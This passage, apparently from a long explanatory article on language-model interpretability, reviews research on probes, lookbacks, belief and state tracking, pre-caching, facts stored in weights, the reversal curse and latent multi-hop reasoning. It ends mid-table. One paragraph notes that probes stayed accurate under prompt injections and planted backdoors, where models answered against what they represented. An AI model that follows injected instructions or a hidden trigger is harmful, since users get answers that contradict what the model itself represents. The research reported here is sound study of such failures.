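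Another explanation is *redundancy*: the model uses the information but has it in more than one place, so removing it from one place can wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use it. In the fourth run of the agreement experiment, blocking attention to the subject in the second layer did not destroy the model's accuracy, because the first layer also carried some of the information. Blocking it in both layers did. In BERT, after Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, so those layers had largely recovered the information.

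Othello-GPT's predictions likewise changed reliably only when researchers edited several layers. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, and the change lasted only once they had repeated the edit in later layers. Nanda and colleagues hypothesize that later layers still read information written before the edit, or that the network repairs itself. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which many layers build the board while others are already using it, so an edit at one layer comes after some layers have used the board and before others have finished building it. No one has yet distinguished between these explanations for Othello-GPT.

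Finally, the probe may have found *the wrong direction*, one that separates its labels but doesn't affect later layers. The Othello work shows how much the choice of labels matters. Sakata and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they also trained a standard linear classifier on the same items. In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's directions had an accuracy of 0.55 and a causality of 0.35, compared with 0.75 and 0.56 for directions derived from the model's own computation. Testing only the classifier's directions would therefore have underestimated how much the model uses this information. A better method might likewise find directions that do control the answer in Qwen3 14B.

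## Does a model work out what follows from a text in advance or when asked?

Suppose a language model reads this story: "Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue. She did not see Carol repaint it red." Someone then asks what colour Anna thinks the cup is. The answer is blue, but the story doesn't state this, so the model has to derive it from what Anna saw. If the story had included "Anna believes the cup is blue", the model could have copied the answer.

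The model might work out Anna's belief as it reads the story and store it in its states at the story's tokens. Or it might record only who did what and who saw it, and derive Anna's belief once the question makes it relevant. Its answer would be the same either way, but its internal states would differ. The model computes its states at the story's tokens before it reaches the question, so anything a researcher finds there was computed in advance.

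There is reason to expect models to wait until asked, because most of what follows from a text will never come up. A story with three characters and four painted objects already involves 12 beliefs about colours, plus 24 more about what one character thinks another believes. Othello-GPT, by contrast, could use the state of the board immediately, because it had to predict a legal move after every token.

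### Fetching an answer with a lookback

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how the open model Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks what characters believe. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. A version with paint would be "Ben paints the cup blue. Carol paints the jug green. What colour does Ben believe the cup is?"

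The model answers with a mechanism called a *lookback*, which resembles a pointer in a computer program. It makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the *address*, goes into the residual stream at an earlier token, beside information that might be needed later (the *payload*). The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. The pointer matches the address, so attention at the later token finds the earlier token and retrieves the payload.

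In these stories the reference information is order of appearance. The model marks Ben, the cup and blue as the first character, object and colour, and Carol, the jug and green as the second. It then needs two lookbacks to answer the question about Ben:

1. While reading the story, the model puts the marks "first character" and "first object" at the token "blue", beside the mark "first colour".
2. When the question mentions Ben and the cup, copies of their marks go to the final token. They match the marks at "blue", so attention fetches "first colour".
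3. "First colour" now acts as a pointer itself. It matches the same mark at "blue", and attention fetches the word.

The most convincing evidence comes from an interchange intervention. The researchers ran the model on a story whose correct answer was coffee and whose other drink was beer. They then replaced the vector at the final token with one from a second story, which had the characters and objects in the opposite order and tea as its answer. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model almost always answered "beer", which was not the right answer to either story. This would happen if the vector at these layers carried only an order mark, which the model then used to pick a drink from the original story. After layer 56 the same replacement produced "tea", so by then the vector carried the drink itself, which the model must have retrieved between layers 52 and 56. The order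 mark took up only 20 of the vector's 8,192 dimensions.

The researchers analysed only the 95.7 per cent of these stories that the model had answered correctly. Parts of their account also held for a model with 405 billion parameters and for a second collection of stories.

So far there is little to derive, because Ben painted the cup himself. In a harder version, the text adds a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which implies that Bob knows what Carla's container holds. To trace how the model uses this sentence, Prakash and colleagues took states from a run in which the character could observe the other and put them into a run in which he couldn't. Replacing just the states at the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Replacing just the states at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between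 layers 23 and 31, the answer changed only when both sets of states were replaced. A lookback would explain this, since changing only the address or only the pointer leaves two copies that no longer match. The researchers could not establish exactly what information the model fetches at this step, but they suspect that the information identifies the character being observed.

These experiments show how the answer reaches the final token. They would not detect a conclusion that the model stored while processing the story but never used.

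### Reading facts out before any question

Because the model links Ben, the cup and blue while it reads, an outside observer should be able to recover such links before anyone asks a question. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) do this with *propositional probes* in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. The probes extract WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." They identify the name or job at each token, then determine which name belongs with which job.

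Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations with the same content. They stayed accurate in three situations where the model's answers did not match the text: prompt injections (instructions inserted into the input), backdoors (triggers planted during training) and gender bias. A model can therefore correctly represent that Laura is the physicist and still answer as if Greg were.

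However, the text states these facts, and they come from a fixed list of possible properties. The result shows that the information needed for a derivation is present early, not that the model has derived anything. Also, the probe, rather than the model, joins the name to the job. On the extraction view this hardly matters, provided that joining them is easy. On the stored-representation view, it matters whether the model joins them itself, and the lookback experiments suggest that it does so when a question requires it.

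### Stated and derived beliefs about Anna

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compared the two versions of Anna's story in open models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families, with 7 or 14 billion parameters. In the stated version, the model had to complete "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is". In the derived version, two characters painted the cup different colours, an observer saw only one of them do it, and the model had to say what colour the observer would believe the cup was. The researchers varied the order of events so that the model could not succeed by repeating the last colour mentioned.

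For each version, they searched for eight directions in the activations that control the answer, so that an interchange intervention along them changes "blue" to "red". They then tested the directions from one version on the other. In models without instruction training, the directions kept 74 to 97 per cent of their effect. In the instruction-trained Qwen model, directions learned from stated beliefs kept only 47 per cent of their effect on derived beliefs, while directions learned from derived beliefs kept 89 per cent of their effect on stated ones. The two sets of directions overlap in about three dimensions, which seem to produce most of the effect.

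Steele and colleagues conclude that stated and derived beliefs end up in a shared *value slot*. When the text states the belief, the model fills the slot directly from the text. Otherwise, it fills the slot through a lookback to what the character saw. To support the two routes, they changed which painter the observer saw, which changed the derived belief in about 99 per cent of cases. When they added a similar clause to a stated belief, the answer stayed the same in every case for Qwen and in 95 per cent for Mistral.

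This second test is weaker than its results make it seem. The correct answer changes in the derived version and stays the same in the stated one, so any system that understood the text would produce the same pattern, whether it worked out the belief while reading or when asked the question. The researchers acknowledge that they have not located the derivation inside the network.

Their results are more informative about what happens when the question is asked. The value slot is not specific to belief. With the text "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red.", directions found using questions about Anna also controlled answers about the real colour, with 87 to 95 per cent of their original effect, compared with 3 per cent for random directions. In one Qwen model, a linear probe perfectly distinguished colour words in the belief clause from those in the reality clause, so this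 information was present at the token, but the slot did not depend on it.

A separate set of directions at the end of the question, which the researchers call a *router*, selects the right colour. They found it by taking a small part of the final vector from an unrelated text, in which someone believes that a different object has a third colour, and inserting it into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. The model then answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, every time. If the inserted part had carried a colour, the model would have named the third one. A matching router for reality made the model answer belief questions with the real colour just as reliably. Each router had at most 28 per cent of its effect when used in the other's place. Erasing the belief router from ordinary runs of OLMo-2 cut accuracy on belief questions from 96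 per cent to zero, while erasing random directions made almost no difference.

The test sentences came from a few templates with a handful of colours, so the same routers may not work in ordinary prose. On Qwen, inserting the belief router into a question that was already about belief sometimes disrupted the answer, which suggests the inserted vectors did not quite match those the model produces itself. The smaller Qwen models met the study's accuracy threshold on only one of five samples of test items, though the 14-billion-parameter model met it on all five.

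If the account is right, a model that reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" represents the colour in one place and, once there is a question, uses something else to select whose colour to report. No single record represents the whole belief, even though the text states it, so a test that looked for the belief at one token would miss it.

A model sometimes cannot work out what follows from a text even when asked. The same study tested questions about what one character thinks another believes. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without instruction training was right only 9 per cent of the time and usually gave the real colour. When a prompt took it through Ben's belief first and then Anna's view of that belief, it was right at least 99 per cent of the time. The answer followed from the text in both cases, but the model could derive it only once the intermediate step was part of the text it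 was reading.

### When the cup changes colour

If a text says that Carol repaints the cup, a model that computes in advance should update the cup's colour when it reads that sentence. Early evidence suggested that models do this. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that linear probes could read the current properties of people and objects from the internal states of two older models, BART and T5, as a text unfolded. Editing those states also changed what the models wrote in predictable ways.

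*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result in larger models. The researchers used texts that described seven boxes, then gave instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ended with "Box 1 contains the". They trained some probes to predict which box each object was in, and others to predict only whether an object was in the box named at the end of the text.

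At the final token of CodeLlama-13B, the probes for the whole scene were right about objects in the text less than 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. The probes for the queried box were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The whole-scene probes did no better at the full stop before the question. The network also did not appear to apply the changes one after another from layer to layer. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant pieces of information in parallel once it is clear which box matters.

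A failed linear probe is weak evidence, and the scene might be spread over many tokens. But the researchers also checked the tokens of each instruction and could not read the box's updated contents there either. The model's mistakes also fit their account. When an instruction removes the jar from Box 2, the model attaches a tag to "jar" that makes it a less likely answer to a question about any box. A model with an up-to-date record of Box 2 would not need such a crude tag. The researchers used the tag to predict new kinds of error, and the models made them.

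Transformers can keep a running record if their training requires it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the new order after every move. Even so, they did not seem to apply the moves one at a time. Their states fitted a method that relies on the fact that moves can be grouped in any way that keeps their order:

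$$a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4 = (a_1 a_2)(a_3 a_4)$$

One layer combines neighbouring moves into pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and so on, so seven layers can cover 100 moves. Applying one move per layer would take 100 layers. Some models also first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders.

Halfway through this process, the network represents, for example, the combined effect of the last eight moves. It does not yet represent the order of the objects after a long sequence, which can still only be derived from what the network represents at that layer. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same method for situations described in ordinary language.

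Tang and colleagues suspect that the box texts let models avoid this work because they name every object, so the answer is always somewhere in the text. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) classifies such problems by difficulty. In the easiest problems, nothing changes after the text states it, so the model only has to retrieve it. In somewhat harder ones, each update sets a value outright, as in "Carol paints the cup red", and the latest such sentence gives the answer. In the hardest, an update can depend on the current state in any way. "Carol swaps the colours of the cup and the jug" names no colour, so a reader has to know what the colours were before. Looking back at one sentence is enough for the first two kinds of problem, but a long series of swaps requires computation over the whole sequence, whether the model does it in advance or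 when asked.

### Preparing for later tokens or leaving something useful behind

Information at an early token can help later even if the model did not compute it for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why such information is there. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one token because later tokens will need it, even if it doesn't help to predict the next word. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps to predict the next word, and the result happens to be useful at later tokens. For example, the information that Anna is watching Ben would be a breadcrumb if the model computed it to predict the next sentence and then reused it to answer a question a page later. If the model also worked out what Anna would believe after Carol's repainting, and this didn't help to predict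 the next word, that would be pre-caching.

To separate the two, the researchers used *myopic* training. Training normally adjusts the computation at each token to reduce errors at both that token and later ones. Myopic training adjusts it only to reduce errors at that token. A myopic model can still use its earlier states, but it isn't trained to make them useful for later tokens.

They first built a task that is very hard without preparation. At each step $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ that is either 0 or 1, and has to output

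$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the answer is just the current number. When it is on, the answer depends on the sines of the previous ten numbers. A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each step and add them up later. In one experiment the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time, so about 90 per cent of the sines would never be needed ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). The normally trained network computed them in advance anyway. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes recovered the sine of each number after the first layer. The probes could not have computed it themselves, because a linear function of $x$ predicts $\sin(10x)$ very poorly.

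Pre-caching mattered much less for ordinary text. A model the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached a prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier states at all scored 5.33, so about 94 per cent of the benefit of earlier states required no preparation. In a second family of models, pre-caching became more important with size, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. That model is small by current standards, and the training texts were only 64 tokens long, which left little later text for preparation to help with. The small gap between normal and myopic training is therefore weak evidence of how much today's models prepare when they read a long document.

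### Keeping track of probabilities

A text often leaves its reader uncertain, so a good predictor needs probabilities. Suppose Ben's cup is either blue or red. Each day a witness writes down its colour and is right 80 per cent of the time. Each night Ben has a 10 per cent chance of repainting the cup the other colour. The text consists only of the witness's reports, such as "blue, blue, red". A process like this, which moves at random between hidden states and produces visible tokens, is called a *hidden Markov model*.

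An ideal reader who knows these figures would keep a running probability for each hidden state and update it after every token:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the list of probabilities, and the entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the chance that a process in state $i$ produces token $x$ and moves to state $j$. Every entry of the vector $\mathbf{1}$ is 1, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the reader starts at 50 per cent, the probability that the cup is blue the next morning is 74 per cent after one report of "blue", 84 per cent after a second, and 55 per cent if the third report is "red". Someone who had read only "red" would be at 26 per cent, so the two readers should make different predictions even though the last word they read is the same.

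Researchers call such a list of probabilities a *belief state*, which has nothing to do with beliefs like Anna's. When plotted, all the belief states that a process can lead to form a characteristic shape, the *belief-state geometry*. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these shapes in small transformers. One of their processes had three hidden states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. After training, a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which text, the map did not reproduce it.

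Another process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. The network's states distinguished cases that call for the same next-token prediction but different later ones, so the network kept more than it needed for the next token. Distances between its states matched distances between ideal belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). This was not inevitable, because a transformer could have looked back at the first bit when predicting the third. However, the full geometry of the belief states could be read only from all the layers together, so no single later layer would have it ready to use.

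Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use these probabilities to update or predict, and the processes they studied had at most five hidden states. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that intermediate states form fractals related to the ideal ones but different from them. They attribute the difference to limits that the transformer's design places on updating.

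The idea is hard to test on ordinary English because nobody can write down the hidden states behind the text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known hidden state to generated text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations slightly in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone. For comparison, he calculated the belief states of an ideal observer who knew the ring and the first model's exact probabilities.

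A linear probe on the new model's best layer predicted these belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.49. It picked the active direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer and 12.5 per cent for guessing. A control model trained on text that jumped between the eight directions in no particular order did almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.41, so most of the result comes from recognising what the recent text is like. The remaining 0.08 reflects what the model had learned about how the hidden variable moves. The two models did equally well on stretches before the first change, where knowing about the ring doesn't help even the ideal observer.

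The model's representations of the eight states also formed a ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only text from before the first change so that traces of a neighbouring state could not produce the ring. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted these averages best, but it did not stand out in the control models. This is good evidence that a model can learn the structure of a hidden variable from realistic text. Jerpelea ran no interventions, so it is unknown whether the model uses either the probabilities or the ring.

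### What makes a model compute early

The clearest evidence about timing comes from *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), which varied where the question appeared in the prompt. The researchers gave Llama-70B lists of items and asked it, for example, to find the fruit. When the question came after the list, a few attention heads in the middle layers selected the item. At the end of the prompt, these heads formed a compact representation of "is this a fruit?" and compared it with every item. When the researchers copied this representation into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list, the model chose the fruit in that list 86 per cent of the time.

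When the question came before the list, the same copying had little effect, because the model had checked each item while reading and stored a mark on the ones that matched. Sen Sharma and colleagues borrow two terms from programming, *lazy* for computing a result on demand and *eager* for computing it in advance. The same model does both, and the order of the prompt alone can determine whether it has already stored which items answer the question or must still work that out.

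Models also compute some things before any question is asked, apparently because these help predict almost any text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations after each sentence of a story, with no mention of emotions in the prompt. In separate runs, they stopped at the same points and asked the model to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes on the recorded activations predicted these ratings well, and pushing the activations towards an emotion shifted the ratings. A story's mood affects what is likely to come next, so the model's representation of it could easily be a breadcrumb.

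A model is more likely to wait until it is asked before working out what Anna believes about a cup, because her belief seldom affects the next word and the model can usually recover it later by looking back. The experiments on lookbacks and on the value slot also put the question after the story, the order in which waiting is most likely. If models handle stories as they handle lists, a model that read "What colour will Anna think the cup is?" before the story would mark the answer as soon as it reached the sentence about what she saw.

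## Do facts held in the weights serve as premises?

When a story states that Ben painted the cup blue, a model can attend to the word "blue" whenever it needs the colour. No earlier token contains a fact the model learned in training, so the weights have to supply it, as with "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France. But a model that can produce a fact on request may still be unable to use it as a premise. A person who knows that Anya was born in October can answer a question about her birth month in any wording, work out that the month has an even number, and name her when asked who was born in October. A model might only be able to reproduce the fact in the form in which it learned it.

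### Facts a model can recite but not extract

This question is hard to test on ordinary language models, because they are trained on so much text that a correct answer may repeat part of it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small transformers from scratch on six-sentence biographies of these people, which began with sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked the same kinds of question about the other half.

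When each person had only one biography, the model learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute more than 99 per cent of the time when given the start of a biography. But it correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the other half. It did best on birth dates (33 per cent), which always came directly after the name. A model with 682 million parameters that had read every biography 1,350 times also failed. When each person instead had five biographies, with different wording and the sentences in random order, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent.

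To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on the last layer at several points in each biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was about 2 per cent accurate until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. In the model trained on varied biographies, the probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. Other probes, given only the person's name, were accurate for roughly the attributes that the model could answer questions about.

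The first model had apparently learned to produce "Meta Platforms" in response to all the preceding text in Anya's biography, including her birth date and university, so a question containing only her name did not trigger it. In Cummins's terms, this looks like an instruction that the model executes when given a particular text. Both models had the fact in their weights, but in the second her name was enough to trigger it, so many differently worded questions could use the same route to the answer, as Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires.

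A model can learn the better form without varied text about every person. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with varied biographies to the training data, accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. The model had presumably learned a general way to attach attributes to names and applied it to the original people too. Mixing questions and answers into the training from the start also helped, giving 86.6 per cent accuracy with one biography per person.

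### Simple operations on a stored fact

In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took a model that could state nearly everyone's attributes and trained it on simple tasks that used them. One task was to say whether a person's birth month was even-numbered. For others, they gave each of the 100 subjects of study an invented "luckiness" score and asked the model which of two people had studied the luckier subject, or how much the subjects' scores differed. The model either answered directly or first wrote down the attributes it needed.

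| Task | People in the further training | Guessing | Direct answer | Attribute written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even birth month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Even birth month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Later birth month? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Luckier subject? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Difference in luckiness | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can't efficiently perform even one operation on a stored fact without first writing the fact down. The results for birth months are better than this suggests, since the model eventually learned the task and applied it to new people. But it needed tens of thousands of examples to learn a rule about twelve months, which should take a few dozen. With 100 subjects to rank, the model barely beat guessing even after 2.5 million examples.

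Some models could also give a person's full birth date but not the year alone. The biographies wrote dates in the American order, with the year last, so the models had learned to produce the year after the month and day. The difficulty arose when the input to an operation had to come from memory, not with arithmetic in general. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in a prompt was even without writing out the sum.

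One possible reason is that the model finished recalling the month only in its last layers, leaving no later layers to work out whether the month's number was even. If the model writes "October", the word becomes part of the text, and all the layers can process it on the next run.

### The reversal curse

The same models failed almost completely when questions gave a person's details and asked for the name. They could produce Anya's birth date and workplace from her name, but could not produce even her first name from all of those details. Varying the biographies did not help as long as the name came first. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li put some attributes before the name in the biographies.

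Lukas Berglund and colleagues found the same effect independently in 2023 and named it the *reversal curse*. A model that learns "A is B" in training doesn't automatically learn "B is A". In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with famous texts. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could produce the next one 65.9 per cent of the time but the previous one only 0.8 per cent of the time. It did better with the Bible, where it could write down a verse's number, subtract one and recite the verse with that number.

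This asymmetry is some of the best evidence that a model's weights hold instructions rather than premises. The instruction "if the text asks for Anya's birth date, write October 2, 1996" doesn't help someone who starts from the date, whereas the premise "Anya was born on October 2, 1996" can be used in both directions. Berglund's team also found that models could reverse a statement in the prompt, so the asymmetry came from how the weights held the fact, not from an inability to reason backwards.

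People find some reversals hard too. Most can recite the alphabet much more easily forwards than backwards, and nobody concludes that they lack beliefs about the order of the letters. But Anya's birth date is a single fact, not a long sequence, and a person who could state it on request could normally also identify her from it.

### What has changed since 2023

The biography models were tiny, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Developers have also acted on some of the findings. Allen-Zhu (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to eight billion parameters on Nemotron-CC, a collection of web text filtered for quality and partly rewritten by a language model. Rewriting gives a model the same fact in several forms, as the varied biographies did. Nvidia reported that models trained on this collection scored, on average, three points higher than models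 trained on a second collection and seven points higher than models trained on a third, although the collections differed in more than rewriting.

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question. Once a model has written "Anya was born in October", it has no trouble with the remaining steps, so many of the old failures have disappeared in everyday use. This makes models more useful but doesn't reveal much about their weights, because the model can read the fact from its own text in later steps. To study what the weights can do alone, researchers tell a model to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

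Even under that restriction, the 2023 conclusion no longer holds. In January of that year, the AI researcher Leo Gao proposed testing whether future models could, without writing any steps, add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, found that two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both answered correctly in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of similar sums, they were right 86 and 89 per cent of the time, respectively. These models can evidently calculate with two facts from memory without writing either down.

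### From Dallas to Austin

A model can recall both numbers in a sum at the same time. A two-step question is harder because the second fact depends on the first. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a person recalls that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They approximated the model's activity with a large set of *features*, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, and estimated how strongly each feature influenced later ones. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together, these two groups of features activated a feature that favours saying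 "Austin".

The researchers then tested this account by suppressing the Texas features and adding California features recorded while the model processed a different prompt. The model now answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas" and nothing about Sacramento, so the model must have used the state to find the capital.

They also found a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. The names of two large Texan cities often appear together, so a model could learn to associate them without reference to the state. Within a single run, then, "Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas" was partly a derived belief and partly something closer to a memorised answer. This fits Beckmann and Queloz's (2025) more general claim, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, that sophisticated mechanisms in these models work alongside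 simple shortcuts rather than replacing them.

A model's correct answers to ordinary two-step questions are hard to interpret because it may have used a shortcut. It might answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" with "Yoko Ono" because it has often read her name near the song's title. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer "the United States" because it has often read her name in texts that mention that country. It might also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

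### Two facts from separate documents

Researchers can rule out shortcuts by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, who was married to whom in a fictional world and where each spouse was born. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers wrote every fact in 30 ways, which should have avoided the problem with the single biographies. They trained the models on worked examples of two-step questions about 450 of the couples, then asked about 243 others.

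The models recalled the individual facts well. They usually answered two-step questions correctly when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the correct city was then no more likely than a city picked at random from the other answers.

When both facts were in the prompt, or had appeared in the same training document, the models sometimes did combine them without writing. In the second case, however, the models may have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing.

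In the most informative condition, the model had to combine an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had a certain favourite programming language, such as Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. No document had connected her with the creator. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the real ones about 65 per cent of the time, so if it had combined them perfectly, it would have answered about 65 per cent of the questions correctly. Across 63 types of question, it answered about 20 per cent correctly, so it could combine facts from separate documents but usually failed to.

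Balesni and colleagues found this contrast surprising and suggest only a partial explanation. When a model learns "Russ is married to Hay", training rewards it for producing "Hay" as output. When it learns "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to respond to "Hay" as input. These two representations of Hay may not match, in which case the result of the first recall can't start the second. Scala might be easier because it appeared in thousands of training contexts, so the model has one representation of it that works as both output and input, whereas Hay appeared in only two facts. That is a guess, but it would explain why written reasoning helps so much, since "Hay" becomes an input once the model has written it.

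### Why the order of the layers matters

A more basic limitation is that a transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so the second fact can help only if it is stored in layers after the point where the model recalls the first.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it works out "Texas" from "Dallas" by layer 20 (the layer numbers here are invented). If the connection from Texas to Austin is in layer 30, the model can answer, because "Texas" is in the residual stream when layer 30 reads it. If that connection is in layer 10, the model can't use it, because layer 10 ran before "Texas" was in the stream and the model can't return to that layer. It might still answer "What is the capital of Texas?" correctly, because then "Texas" is available from the first layer.

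If each fact were equally likely to be in any layer, the two would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues point out that models should then get at least half of the two-step questions right, since some facts may be stored in several places. Chance-level results suggest that the order of the facts is not the only problem. To check, they taught Llama 3 8B the marriages by changing only its early layers and the birthplaces by changing only later ones. The model still failed the two-step questions. This training also made it worse at recalling the individual facts, so the experiment is not a clean test, but it is further evidence that the right order is not enough.

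Depth also limits how many steps a model can take. If a model has 80 layers and each recall takes 20 of them, it can chain at most four recalls. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on questions with two, three and four steps. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, while the training data they needed grew exponentially. Starting with easier questions reduced the need for data but did not remove it.

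### Measurements from 2026

Greenblatt's January 2026 study used real facts that models could already recall but that rarely occur together. To answer one three-step question, a model has to recall Pushkin's age at death, then the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals that number, then that state's flower. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the individual facts 99.7 per cent of the time, so few of its errors can be due to missing facts.

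GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 per cent of the two-step questions and 3.9 per cent of the three-step ones. Newer models did much better, especially when the prompt ended with filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with filler | Three steps | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

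All the models scored at or near chance on four-step questions. The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because users can't turn off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimates a little under a 10 per cent chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the scores.

Filler adds positions at which the model can compute in parallel, which perhaps gives it several attempts at the same recall. Filler contains no information about the question and adds no layers, so any route from the question to the answer still passes through each layer at most once.

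Greenblatt also put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt, so that Opus 4.5 only had to look them up. With the question and tables repeated, it answered every two-step and three-step question correctly and more than three quarters of the four-step ones. So for a model of this size, most of the difficulty is in recalling facts from the weights, and little is in connecting them. Smaller models can struggle even to connect facts given in the prompt. Allen-Zhu's eight-billion-parameter transformers read three birth years and statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and then had to give Bob's birth year. At best they were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three years.

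The newest measurements are of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…* (2026), Rohan Subramani wrote 24 questions and asked Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each one at least 20 times, with written reasoning switched off. One set of questions began with an airport named after an inventor. The model had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani then made the question longer by describing the city that the airport serves instead of naming it.

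| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
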